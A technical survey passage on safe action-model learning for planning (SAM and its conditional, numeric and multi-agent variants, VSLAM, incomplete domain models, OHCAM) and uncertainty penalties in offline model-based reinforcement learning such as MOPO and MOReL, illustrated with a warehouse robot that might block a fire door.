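Juba and colleagues' logistics example has two facts, at(truck, location) and on(truck, package), and three actions. Moving a truck involves two locations, so there are two ways to fill in "at". Loading and unloading each involve one truck, one package and one location, so there is one way to fill in each fact for each of them. There is no way to fill in "on" for a move, which involves no package. The sum is therefore 2 + 1 + 1 for "at" and 0 + 1 + 1 for "on", or 6 in total. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5%,

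$$20 \times (2\ln 3 \times 6 + \ln 20) \approx 324$$

A separate fact for a package's location would raise the sum to 8 and the bound to 412.

The bound comes from counting the possible models. Each of the six fillings can appear in the preconditions as a fact, as its negation or not at all, and likewise in the effects, so there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, models. A model is inadequate if it would forbid some step in more than 5% of new trajectories. SAM can return a particular inadequate model only if all 324 recorded trajectories are consistent with it, which has a probability of at most $0.95^{324}$. Even multiplied by the number of models, this is below 5%, so the probability that SAM returns any inadequate model is also below 5%.

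The bound doesn't depend on the number of trucks or locations, because SAM learns one description for all of them. Stern and Juba's original algorithm learned a separate description for each combination of objects, so it needed separate examples of a move from A to B and a move from B to C.

In practice SAM often needs far fewer trajectories. Three short ones, with eight actions between them, are enough to learn the true logistics model. In tests on 12 benchmark domains, SAM recovered the true model from one trajectory in 11 domains and from two in the twelfth. On the largest Floortile problem it needed 16 recorded steps, compared with 52 for FAMA, which doesn't guarantee safety. An agent in a real warehouse couldn't tell when SAM had found the true model, because it wouldn't have that model to compare against, as the researchers did.

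### Problems left unsolved

Because SAM's model is conservative, the planner sometimes finds no plan where one exists. In Stern and Juba's example, a truck drives from A to B, picks up a package, drives to C and unloads it. After this single trajectory, the model allows the drive from A to B only when the package is at B. A second trajectory with the package elsewhere removes this requirement.

No other safe learner could allow more from the same records. If a literal was true before every recorded use of an action, one model consistent with the records requires it, and that model may be the real one. A learner that drops the literal therefore can't guarantee that its plans are safe.

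Failing to solve a problem can also cause harm. If the robot finds no plan for moving a pallet away from a fire exit, the exit stays blocked. The bound offers little protection against such failures because it weights all problems equally. If emergencies make up 1% of problems, a model can solve 95% of all problems and none of the emergencies.

Some reinforcement learning methods use a softer form of the same caution, penalizing unfamiliar states in a neural model instead of forbidding them.

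### Conditional effects

SAM's proof assumes that an action's effects always occur. Suppose that only wide pallets block doors, and that the log contains only narrow pallets stored by clear doors and wide pallets stored by doors that were already blocked. The narrow pallets rule out a blocked door or a wide pallet as a precondition, and the wide pallets rule out a clear door or a narrow pallet. No door changes in the log, so SAM allows a wide pallet to be stored by a clear door and predicts that the door will stay clear.

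In 2024 work on conditional effects, Mordoch and colleagues solved this with an algorithm called Conditional-SAM. For each possible effect, the algorithm lists the conditions that might trigger it. It removes a condition if the condition held and the effect didn't follow, or if the effect appeared without the condition. In the log above, "the pallet is wide" stays on the list for blocking the door, so the model forbids wide pallets by clear doors. One record of a wide pallet blocking a clear door is then enough to learn the conditional effect and remove the restriction.

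The lists can be very long. With 30 facts, there are 60 possible conditions of one literal, 1,740 of two and 32,480 of three. Mordoch and colleagues proved that for conditions of up to $n$ literals, with $|F|$ facts and $|A|$ actions, any safe learner needs a number of trajectories that grows at least in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(|F|\,|A|\left(\frac{|F|}{3n}\right)^{n} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

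If a particular combination of facts has not appeared in the learner's data, it might trigger an unwanted effect, so a safe model has to forbid the action whenever that combination holds.

A person must set the maximum $n$ in advance, and the guarantee fails if it is too low. Suppose a pallet blocks the door only when the pallet is wide and the aisle is narrow, but $n$ is 1. If the records show a clear door with a wide pallet in a wide aisle and with a narrow pallet in a narrow aisle, the algorithm rules out both "wide pallet" and "narrow aisle" as single conditions. The model then allows a wide pallet in a narrow aisle and wrongly predicts a clear door. The algorithm also assumes that an action has at most one condition for each effect. In the flu-medicine example, this assumption excludes a medicine that causes the same allergic reaction either in patients with a rare blood type or in those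 who haven't slept.

In tests on six domains, planners using the learned models solved every test problem in three, 25% in CityCar, 16% in Briefcase and none in Nurikabe. The learned preconditions were so complicated that the planners ran out of time or memory. Excessive caution can't explain the CityCar and Briefcase results, because those models allowed at least 99% of the actions that were really possible. In CityCar, the planners solved fewer problems with more training data, because the smallest dataset left out an action with complicated effects.

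### Numbers, hidden facts, chance and other agents

Weights, distances and fuel levels need a different way to generalize. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) describes N-SAM, which assumes that numeric preconditions are linear limits. Under that assumption, a robot that has lifted 50 kg and 80 kg can also lift any weight in between. With several variables, N-SAM allows an action only within the convex hull of the recorded values, the smallest shape without dents that contains them. It learns numeric effects by linear regression.

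With $n$ numeric variables, N-SAM needs at least $n+1$ sufficiently different records before it allows an action. An improved version, N-SAM*, needs only one. But some numeric preconditions still cannot be learned. In *Learning Numeric Planning Domain Models From Positive Observations*, Watted, Mordoch and Stern describe an action that requires $x \ge y$, where every pair $(x, y)$ that occurs lies on a circle. The convex hull of any recorded points contains no other point of the circle, so N-SAM forbids the action at every new point, however long the log is.

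Rounding can also break the guarantee. In one set of tests by Watted and colleagues, plans made with N-SAM's models failed on 13% of the Minecraft problems because the planners tolerated small numeric errors that added up.

When sensors miss some facts, a learner can no longer apply SAM's steps unchanged. Suppose the log records that the door was clear before the robot stored a pallet, but not whether it was clear afterwards. Deleting the precondition "the door is blocked" would be a mistake, because the learner cannot learn the blocking effect from this record. A safe learner can delete that precondition only when the evidence also shows whether storing a pallet blocks the door, so gaps in the log lead to more cautious models. Le, Juba and Stern published safe learners for partly observed states in 2024.

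Juba and Stern extended the approach to actions with chance effects in 2022. For such actions, a learner cannot guarantee exact predictions. If storing a pallet blocks the door 3% of the time, there is still about a 5% chance that 100 recorded uses contain no blocked door. At best, a learner can be right about the probabilities with high confidence.

With several agents, the log may not show which of them caused a change. If a door is blocked after one robot stores a pallet while another drops a crate, either action could have blocked it. *Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations*, by Mordoch, Karat and colleagues, presents two algorithms for this problem. MA-SAM combines records to work out which action had which effect, while MA-SAM+ can also treat actions that always occur together as a single joint action. Both assume that simultaneous actions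 don't interfere with each other. The number of trajectories that a safe learner needs can grow exponentially with the number of agents. The same analysis shows that, for one agent, the amount of data SAM needs is optimal.

A related ambiguity arises when one object fills two roles in an action. Juba and colleagues' extended algorithm allows such an action only where the ambiguity makes no difference, but the model it gives the planner can grow exponentially.

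### Giving up part of the guarantee

Two methods from 2026 accept some false predictions in order to solve more problems. SAM-SVM, by Watted and colleagues, invents examples of states where an action is impossible. One version places them just outside the convex hull. The other, called NUO, uses recorded states outside the hull in which the agent took a different action. SAM-SVM then draws straight boundaries between the real and the invented examples, which usually allow the action in more states than the hull does.

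A hybrid method first looks for a plan with N-SAM's model and uses SAM-SVM's only if there is none. The table shows the results with 50 trajectories and NUO. A failed plan contains an action that is impossible in the real domain.

| Domain | N-SAM: solved | N-SAM: failed plans | SAM-SVM: solved | SAM-SVM: failed plans | Hybrid: solved | Hybrid: failed plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 80% | 0% | 85% | 0% | 87% | 0% |
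| Depots | 66% | 0% | 94% | 2% | 96% | 1% |
| Driverlog | 57% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 72% | 0% |
| Farmland | 95% | 0% | 26% | 73% | 96% | 4% |
| Minecraft | 12% | 13% | 65% | 5% | 65% | 5% |
| Rovers | 49% | 0% | 62% | 35% | 69% | 28% |
| Sailing | 97% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 96% | 4% |
| Satellite | 6% | 0% | 37% | 35% | 39% | 33% |

The hybrid solved more problems than N-SAM in seven of the eight domains. But in Satellite it produced almost as many failed plans as working ones. N-SAM did badly there partly because it learned an average of 3,308 numeric preconditions. PlanMiner, an older learner without a safety guarantee, solved 91% of the Satellite problems with no failed plans. It did well in domains with few numeric preconditions and badly in those with many.

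SAM-SVM also deletes every precondition that requires a fact to be false. Watted and colleagues did this because SAM had learned six unnecessary preconditions of this kind for driving a truck in Driverlog. They acknowledge that deleting them all loses the guarantee in some domains. In the warehouse, the risk depends on how the designer names the facts. If all the recorded doors were blocked, SAM-SVM keeps blocked(door) as a precondition when the vocabulary has that fact, but when it has clear(door) instead, SAM learns the precondition "not clear" and SAM-SVM deletes it. The model then allows the robot to store a pallet by a clear door and predicts that the door stays clear.

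NOAM, the online learner with the Minecraft sticks, collects its own data. For each problem, it first tries to plan with a safe model from N-SAM. If there is no plan, it tries an optimistic model that also learns from failed actions. If that doesn't work either, it explores, preferring actions whose outcome would be informative. Mordoch and colleagues tested both of its models after 80 training problems in each domain:

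| Domain | Possible actions allowed: safe | Possible actions allowed: optimistic | Solved: safe | Solved: optimistic | Failed plans: optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 79% | 98% | 97% | 97% | 3% |
| Depots | 24% | 99% | 71% | 94% | 1% |
| Driverlog | 52% | 100% | 53% | 100% | 0% |
| Farmland | 41% | 83% | 95% | 91% | 5% |
| Pogo | 36% | 93% | 81% | 24% | 76% |
| Rovers | 68% | 99% | 50% | 88% | 0% |
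| Sailing | 73% | 95% | 71% | 63% | 17% |
| Satellite | 7% | 97% | 24% | 71% | 2% |
| Sword | 22% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 7% |

The safe model produced no plans with impossible actions. It also solved 96% of the Sword problems while allowing only 22% of the possible actions, so a very restrictive model can still be useful if it allows the right ones. In Pogo, a Minecraft task of crafting a pogo stick, the optimistic model's average precision for preconditions rounded to 1.00, but 76% of its plans failed because the planner kept relying on the model's few errors.

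NOAM is better suited to simulators than to warehouses because Mordoch and colleagues assume that a failed action changes nothing, and they let the agent make up to 50,000 failed attempts while exploring. In a warehouse, a robot that tests whether a weak floor can bear a heavy pallet may break the floor.

### A sound and a complete model side by side

SAM returns one cautious model, so the user can't tell which of the model's preconditions are real. VSLAM, the algorithm by Aineto and Scala, represents the set of all models consistent with the records. This set is called a version space, and VSLAM stores only its boundaries.

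The smallest set of effects consistent with an action's recorded uses contains every literal that became true during at least one use, and the largest contains every literal that was true after every use. The most cautious set of preconditions contains every literal that was true before every use. Combining these preconditions with the smallest set of effects gives the same sound model as SAM.

VSLAM learns the least cautious preconditions from failures. If an action fails, at least one of its real preconditions must have been false. If only one remaining candidate was false, it must be a real precondition, and if several were false, VSLAM keeps them as alternatives. If the log contains only successes, the least cautious model has no preconditions.

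The complete model allows an action if any consistent model allows it, and predicts every outcome that any consistent model predicts. If every recorded door was already blocked, the sound model forbids the robot from storing a pallet by a clear door. The complete model allows this action and predicts that the door may stay clear or become blocked.

A plan from the sound model will work, and if the complete model yields no plan, none exists. If only the complete model yields a plan, the records aren't enough to determine whether a working plan exists, and the robot needs more data or a person's help.

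Aineto and Scala tested both models on four domains, after adding irrelevant parameters to the actions to make learning harder. They used the F1 score to measure how well each model distinguished possible actions from impossible ones. The complete model generally scored higher with few records, and the sound model with more. The sound model also scored higher in the block-stacking domain, where most attempted actions fail.

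### When the guarantee fails

SAM's proof assumes that the records are accurate. Suppose the log contains a single use of store(pallet, door), where the door was clear beforehand and the camera fails to register that it is blocked afterwards. SAM deletes the precondition "the door is blocked" and doesn't learn that the action blocks the door, which is the omission it should prevent. A later, correct record can still add the effect. But if a false reading adds an effect that the action doesn't have, SAM never removes it.

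Juba and colleagues expect that SAM could handle random sensor errors if their rate is known, or is the same for every fact, though the model would be safe only with high probability. If the world also involves chance and the error rates are unknown and differ between facts, learning a safe model seems impossible. The learner can't distinguish a real precondition that a sensor sometimes misreads from a fact that usually happens to be true.

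Other people's actions can cause SAM to learn a wrong model even when the sensors work perfectly. If a worker moves each pallet away from the door before the camera takes its next picture, the log shows a clear door before and after, and SAM learns that storing pallets doesn't block doors. The guarantee also holds only while the world works as it did when the log was made. If the warehouse later fits doors that open outwards, pallets that used to be harmless may block them, but nothing in the old records would lead SAM to forbid storing pallets there.

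VSLAM can reveal some of these failures because contradictory records leave its version space empty. SAM as written has no such check. If storing a pallet blocks a clear door in one record but leaves a clear door clear in another, SAM keeps the blocking effect. But VSLAM detects only contradictions. The log in which wide pallets were stored only beside doors that were already blocked contains none, because a model without any blocking effect fits every record.

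Even if the vocabulary has a symbol for a blocked door, SAM, like SIFT, needs the log to name the door. If the log records only store(pallet), SAM can learn neither the effect nor the protective precondition. If there is no symbol for a blocked door, any protection has to come from outside the learned model, for example from human feedback or from limits on how much the robot may change its surroundings.

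Adding facts to the vocabulary as a precaution raises Juba and colleagues' bound. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, each additional way of filling in a fact adds about 44 trajectories, so if ten actions each involve one door, adding blocked(door) adds about 440. Until the robot has used each action by both clear and blocked doors, the new fact also adds preconditions that may be unnecessary.

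## Planning with lists of possible preconditions and effects

A conservative model such as SAM's forbids an action wherever the records leave its result in doubt. An engineer who suspects that a particular precondition or effect is missing can instead add it to the model as a possibility for the planner to take into account. For example, the warehouse robot's designer might suspect that storing a pallet beside a door could block the door. A model of this kind, called an incomplete domain model, lists each action's possible preconditions and effects alongside its known ones. Each possible item has a weight, which is the modeller's estimate of the chance that it is real.

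### Completions and robustness

The definitions come from Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*. Every possible item is a yes-or-no question, and answering all of them produces an ordinary action model, called a completion. With $K$ possible items there are $2^K$ completions, so ten doubts give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. If the doubts are independent, the probability of a completion $D_i$ is the product of the weights of the items it includes and one minus the weight of each item it leaves out. Items without a stated weight get ½. The robustness of a plan $\pi$ is the total probability of the completions in which it reaches the goal:

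$$R(\pi) = \sum_{i\,:\,\pi \text{ reaches the goal in } D_i} \Pr(D_i)$$

Suppose the model lists blocked(door) as a possible effect of store(pallet, door) with weight 0.3. The planner can store the pallet beside the door or take a detour to a space deeper in the warehouse.

| Goal | Robustness of storing by the door | Robustness of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Pallet stored and door clear | 0.7 | 1 |
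| Pallet stored | 1 | 1 |

If the goal doesn't include keeping the door clear, both plans have a robustness of 1. A planner that breaks ties by length then picks the plan that stores the pallet by the door, with a 30% chance of blocking it. The model lists this possible effect, but robustness measures only how likely the plan is to reach the goal.

Robustness also treats all failures as equally bad. In the earlier example with rewards, storing a pallet had a reward of 10, blocking the door had a penalty of 100, and the deeper space was worth 8. With a weight of 0.3, the space by the door is worth 10 − 30 = −20 on average, and the deeper space is better whenever the weight is above 0.02. A planner that accepts any plan with a robustness of at least 0.95 would still use the space by the door at a weight of 0.04.

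### From counting risks to weighing models

The idea goes back to Garland and Lesh (2002), in *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*. Their modeller does not list what an action might do. Everything stays in doubt unless the modeller rules it out, for example by stating that an action never makes a certain fact false or that its list of effects is complete. A program then goes through the plan backwards and collects its risks. One type of risk is that an action has an unlisted precondition. Another is that an action undoes a fact that a later step or the goal needs. (Two further types cover plans that would fail if the model were complete.)

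Garland and Lesh proved that a plan without risks cannot fail if everything the modeller stated is correct. Few plans are free of risks, so the planner generates several and prefers the one with the fewest risks. In a test with seven actions that could go in different orders, 76.7% of all plans worked, compared with 87.6% of the tenth with the fewest risks. When the choice was between alternative actions, the figures were 74.7% and 85.4%. These tests hid preconditions and effects that make facts false, but never effects that make facts true.

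*Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* (Weber and Bryce, 2011) switched to lists of possible preconditions and effects. Each way of settling which listed items are real is called a completion. The paper's planner, DeFault, builds a logical formula that describes the completions in which a plan fails, and it favours plans that fail in few of them. In the paper's worked example, five uncertain items give 32 completions, and the plan works in only six. Because exact counting is slow, the most successful versions of DeFault count the smallest sets of uncertain items that would together break the plan. Compared with a planner that ignored the uncertain items, the simplest of these versions found a plan that worked in more completions on 629 problems and in fewer on 155. But it solved only 1,075 problems, while the other planner solved 1,751.

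Nguyen and colleagues added the weights and also changed what happens when a step fails. In DeFault's calculations, one failed action ruins the plan. Nguyen and colleagues assume that a failed action changes nothing and the agent carries on. Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Robust planning with incomplete domain models*, call this rule generous execution. It allows a planner to add backup steps, and it can raise the robustness score. A two-step plan in the 2011 paper scores ¾ under this rule and ½ if any failed step ruins the plan. NOAM relies on a similar assumption, which does not hold when a heavy pallet breaks a weak floor.

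Lists of possible preconditions and effects reversed how planners treat effects that nobody thought about. Garland and Lesh's program treats an unmentioned effect as possible. With the later lists, an effect that is neither known nor listed as possible occurs in no completion, as in STRIPS. Weber and Bryce prefer these lists because they are shorter when few preconditions and effects are in doubt. But if nobody suspects that a pallet can block a door, a plan that blocks the door with one gets a robustness of 1.

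### Turning doubts into hidden facts

To find robust plans, Nguyen and colleagues translate the problem into conformant probabilistic planning. The planner is given the probability of each starting state but gets no observations during execution. It must find one fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal with at least a required probability $\rho$.

The translation adds a hidden fact for each possible precondition or effect. In the warehouse, the fact "storing blocks doors" is true in the starting state with probability 0.3, and no action changes it. The translated store action has two conditional effects. Both store the pallet, but the one that applies when the hidden fact is true also blocks the door, while the other leaves the door as it was. Each possible starting state corresponds to one completion and has the same probability as that completion. A plan therefore has robustness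 of at least $\rho$ in the original problem exactly when its translation reaches the goal with probability of at least $\rho$.

Translating the problem lets existing planners solve it, but the translation can be very large. An action with ten possible preconditions and effects needs $2^{10}$ conditional effects, one for each combination that could be real. When Weber and Bryce gave translated problems to an existing conformant planner, it solved only 232.

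### One doubt, many pallets

An uncertain precondition or effect either belongs to the true model or doesn't, so it can't change from one attempt to the next as a chance effect can. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a gripper that may be too weak for heavy balls. It can lift either all of them or none, so trying again doesn't help. Their translation therefore creates each hidden fact once and reuses it for every action of the same type.

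Suppose the robot stores ten pallets beside ten clear doors, and the doubt about blocking has a weight of 0.3. The results differ greatly from those for ten independent doubts:

| | One doubt for the action type | A separate doubt for each door |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten doors stay clear | 70% | 2.8% |
| Chance that all ten doors end up blocked | 30% | 0.0006% |
| Average number of blocked doors | 3 | 3 |

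With a single doubt, the ten-pallet plan is as robust as a plan with one pallet. Once the planner has accepted the risk for the first door, the other nine don't make harm more likely, although the possible harm is ten times as large. Checking the first door would resolve the doubt for all ten, but a conformant plan doesn't use observations. An agent that checks the first door and replans would block at most one door.

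Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of shared doubts in a delivery domain with six heavy containers, three in each of two cities. Robots from up to five manufacturers can be used to load them, and for each manufacturer there is a 70% chance that none of its robots can lift heavy containers. With one manufacturer, the best plan has a robustness of 0.3, even though it needs six successful loads, because all six depend on the same doubt. If the doubts were independent, the robustness would be $0.3^6$, or about 0.0007. Raising it above 0.3 requires robots from more than one manufacturer, and with $k$ manufacturers the robustness is $1 - 0.7^k$.

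With five manufacturers available, raising the required robustness from 0.3 to 0.4 lengthened the plan from 48 actions to 66 and the planning time from about four minutes to nine. The planner used robots from all five manufacturers, although two would have been enough, because the translation ignores the cost of actions. No plan could reach a robustness of 0.9, since using all five manufacturers gives only 0.83.

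When an effect depends on the objects involved, a planner shouldn't assume that it occurs either in every instance of an action type or in none. For example, storing a pallet might block a door only if the pallet is wide. Nguyen and colleagues' notation lets a modeller restrict a possible effect to certain objects or make it depend on one of the action's parameters, but their experiments don't use these options.

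### Where the lists come from

People can write the lists when they know where their knowledge is weak. Weber and Bryce give the example of a printer module whose documentation doesn't say which paper sizes it accepts. Pereira and Meneguzzi (2018), in *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models*, suggest also listing facts that an image classifier can't recognize reliably. Neither kind of list covers effects that nobody suspects.

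Lists can also come from data. A learner that keeps several models that fit its records, as VSLAM does, can list as possible the preconditions and effects on which those models differ. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang, 2020) extends this to facts that the vocabulary has no symbol for. In its example, a robot that delivers objects from a 3D printer has no symbol for temperature. The robot watches a person apply coolant to a hot object before delivering it. In the robot's model the coolant achieves nothing, so a person trying to finish quickly should have skipped it.

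The algorithm treats such an unnecessary step, or an unnecessarily long route, as evidence that a fact is missing. It adds a new fact to the preconditions and effects of various actions until every demonstration is a shortest plan. It keeps all the models that achieve this with the fewest changes, then searches for a plan that works in as many of them as possible, again by translating the problem into conformant planning.

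Sharma and colleagues deleted one to three facts from two benchmark domains and supplied two to six demonstrations. Plans made with the incomplete models always failed. Wherever the search finished, plans made with the candidate models always worked and were on average at most 1.25 steps longer than the best possible plan. However, Sharma and colleagues chose the number of demonstrations to make every test succeed, so the perfect score doesn't measure reliability. With three facts missing, one search took about seven hours.

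The method depends on the teacher always choosing a shortest plan in the complete model, and on the missing fact never being part of the goal. If a teacher stores a pallet deep in the warehouse because a later step goes through the door, the algorithm can infer that storing a pallet by the door removes a precondition of that step. But if the teacher keeps the door clear because it is a fire exit, the clear door is part of the goal, which violates the second condition. The algorithm might still explain the detour by inventing a precondition that spaces beside doors don't meet. The robot would then avoid those spaces without any representation of a blocked door. If the shortest route happens to leave the door clear, the demonstration contains no evidence of a missing fact.

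### Settling doubts by acting

According to Weber (2011), an agent with incomplete knowledge of its actions can ignore the gaps, plan around them, ask an expert, or learn by trial and error. Weber and Bryce's agent, Goalie, plans around the gaps and learns from what happens. For example, it may list blocking a door as a possible effect of storing a pallet beside it. If the door was clear and is then blocked, Goalie records the effect as known. If the door stays clear, Goalie removes the effect from the list. If the door was already blocked, Goalie learns nothing about the effect.

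On longer problems, Goalie needed fewer actions and fewer new plans when its planner accounted for uncertainty about preconditions and effects, although this took up to ten times as long on some hard problems. Goalie doesn't avoid actions that may fail, because trying them is its only way to learn. Weber and Bryce left the option of asking an expert for future work.

Goalie can remove a possible effect after a single observation. If only wide pallets block doors and the first pallet observed is narrow, Goalie removes the blocking effect. Plans that put wide pallets beside clear doors then have a robustness of 1.

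In August 2026, *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* introduced OHCAM, a learner that can represent such conditions. It can also learn quantified effects, which change objects that the action doesn't name. In one of its tasks, a robot wipes a plate with a sponge. If there is a can on the plate, wiping knocks the can off, although the action names only the sponge, the mess and the plate.

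For each possible effect, OHCAM starts with three hypotheses: the action never changes the fact, always makes it true, or always makes it false. It adds conditions one at a time when they might explain the data better. The score of a hypothesis $h$ is

$$L(h) = |C_h| \log \alpha + (FP_h + FN_h) \log \varepsilon$$

where $|C_h|$ is the number of conditions and $FP_h + FN_h$ the number of wrong predictions. Both $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are between 0 and 1, so conditions and errors both lower the score. A single wrong prediction makes a hypothesis less likely without eliminating it, which protects OHCAM from sensor errors. It also delays learning about rare effects. On the real robot, $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.1, so a condition cost as much as a wrong prediction. By this formula, an effect with one condition has to occur twice before OHCAM prefers it to the hypothesis that nothing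 happens.

To choose its next action, OHCAM simulates many four-step sequences and looks for the one on which its hypotheses disagree most. It measures disagreement by entropy. If the hypotheses give a probability $p$ that storing a pallet blocks the door, the entropy is

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$, 0.88 at 0.3 and 0.08 at 0.01. OHCAM carries out the first action of the best sequence, updates its hypotheses and plans again.

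OHCAM's developers compared it with four other learners on six domains, with 100 actions of training data each. OHCAM and OLAM chose their own actions, while the others learned mostly from demonstrations by a planner that had the true model. The table shows the share of harder test problems that a planner solved using the models learned by OHCAM and three of its competitors. The fourth competitor, LAMP, ran out of time in five domains and solved no problems in the sixth.

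| Domain | OHCAM | OLAM | Conditional-SAM | Cluster&Intersect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 96% | 20% | 100% | 98% |
| Maintenance | 100% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| Briefcase | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Miconic | 100% | 0% | 82% | 100% |
| CityCar | 70% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Nurikabe | 96% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

OLAM's zeros are unsurprising, since it can't represent conditional effects. Conditional-SAM offers a safety guarantee that OHCAM lacks, but 100 actions were often too few for Conditional-SAM to drop its unnecessary restrictions. OHCAM did far better with data it had collected itself than with data from random actions, and the other learners also solved more problems with OHCAM's data.

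CityCar was the hardest domain because one effect occurs only when the agent destroys a road while a car is on it, which seldom happened during training. OHCAM's models correctly predicted 99.5% of the changes in the test data, but planners using these models solved only 70% of the problems.

OHCAM learned models for two tasks on a real robot arm from 250 actions per task, about 5% of which contained errors. These models solved all ten magnetic-block problems and all five cleaning problems, while models without conditional effects solved 20% and 40%, respectively. The robot attempted each problem once, and again if the camera or arm caused a failure.

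### Whether exploration is safe

OHCAM's exploration is not safe in itself, because it scores actions by how much they would reveal without accounting for the damage they could do. The most direct way to find out whether a pallet stored by a door blocks it is to store one by a clear door. This does little harm if someone can move the pallet away again, but some tests are harder to undo.

This problem arose in the robot experiments, where placing one block on another with a magnet between them could put too much force on the arm's joints. Because some effects were irreversible and could damage the robot, a person supervised all the hardware experiments. In the simulated domains, a destroyed road did no lasting harm because the learner moved on to a new training problem after 25 actions.

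A designer could forbid any experiment that might cause irreversible damage according to at least one plausible hypothesis. The robot could then never settle some doubts by itself, so it would have to plan around them or ask a person. The rule also wouldn't prevent damage that none of the hypotheses predicts. The designer supplies OHCAM's vocabulary, and if it has no symbol for a cracked floor, none of OHCAM's hypotheses can predict that the floor will crack.

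## Uncertainty penalties and ensembles in model-based reinforcement learning

OHCAM looks for actions on which its hypotheses disagree, because trying them is informative. Many reinforcement learning methods measure a similar disagreement between neural networks, but steer the agent away from actions where it is high. Avoiding these actions matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from recorded data. The agent can't try an action to check the model's prediction, so nothing corrects a false prediction before deployment.

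### How an ensemble measures uncertainty

Developers train several networks on the same recorded transitions, usually with different random starting weights and a different order of examples for each. Where the data contain many similar transitions, training pushes all the networks towards the same prediction. Where there are few, the networks have to extrapolate, and they often do so differently. Developers therefore use the size of the disagreement as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. One common measure is the largest difference between any two networks' predictions:

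$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j} \lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a) \rVert$$

where $f_i(s,a)$ is the next state that network $i$ predicts. In principle, this measure ignores chance in the world. If a stack of pallets falls over half the time, well-trained networks all predict a 50% chance and so agree with each other.

Suppose four networks estimate the chance that storing a pallet beside the door blocks it. Three give 0% and the fourth gives 4%, so the average is 1% and the disagreement is 0.04. All four predict that using the deeper space leaves the door clear. With the same rewards as before (10 for storing the pallet and −100 for blocking the door), the space by the door is worth 9 on average and the deeper space is worth 8. A planner that uses only the averages picks the space by the door.

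### A penalty and a boundary

Two methods from 2020 use the uncertainty estimate to change this choice. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtracted a penalty from each predicted reward:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ is an estimate of the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If $u$ is the disagreement and $\lambda$ is 50, the space by the door is worth 9 − 50 × 0.04 = 7. The deeper space is still worth 8, so the planner now chooses it. Any $\lambda$ above 25 gives the same result.

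*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead sets a threshold for disagreement. If the disagreement about an action is above the threshold, the model predicts that the action leads to an invented state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it loses $\kappa$ at every step. With a threshold of 0.03, storing the pallet by the door leads to HALT, and the planner avoids it if $\kappa$ is large enough. MOPO lets an agent take a few doubtful steps for a high reward, while MOReL ends the simulated trajectory at the first one.

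MOReL's boundary resembles the preconditions that SAM keeps, but SAM's proof, unlike MOPO's guarantee, doesn't depend on an estimate of the model's error. Yu and colleagues proved that a policy's penalized value never exceeds its real value if $u$ is at least the model's true error for every state and action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $u$ bounds the total variation distance, it is enough to set $\lambda = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 9 at an effective horizon of 10.

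For a missing blocking effect, the true error is 1, so the penalty must be 9, while an agent can earn at most 10 in total. A penalty this large would almost always rule out the action, but setting $u$ to 1 there requires already knowing that the prediction is wrong.

In practice, Yu and colleagues used a rule of thumb for $u$, which they acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee. Each of their networks predicts a normal distribution over next states, and $u$ is the largest standard deviation that any network predicts. This can be above zero even when the networks agree. If one pallet in ten blocks the door and the networks can't predict which, all of them may predict a 10% chance of a blocked door. Their disagreement is then zero, but the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with that probability is 0.3. MOPO's estimate can therefore capture some effects that disagreement misses, although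 it also penalizes harmless randomness. If no pallet in the data ever blocked a door, both measures may be close to zero.

Both methods did well on simulated walking and running robots. MOPO scored higher than the algorithm it builds on, which has no penalty, on 11 of 12 datasets from the D4RL benchmark. Yu and colleagues also had a four-legged robot run at 30 degrees, using data from a robot trained to run straight ahead. MOPO's average return was 2,531, compared with 14 without the penalty. Kidambi and colleagues found that without the HALT state, performance in several tasks dropped after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, which they took as a sign of model exploitation.

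Later researchers kept these designs but changed parts of them. *MOPO* tried only one uncertainty estimate. Lu and colleagues tested several ensemble-based ones in 2022, according to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024). *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combined MOPO's penalty with PPO, a widely used training algorithm, to train policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated trajectories where the model is unreliable, which amounts to planning with a zero-reward HALT state.

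### Failure with a perfect model

If these penalties help by keeping agents away from wrong predictions, an agent with a perfect model shouldn't need them. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and leaving the rest of training unchanged. Perfect predictions have no uncertainty, so the penalties are all zero and the methods that use them become identical. The table compares MOBILE, the strongest of these methods at the time, with RAVL, Sims and colleagues' own method. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

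| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
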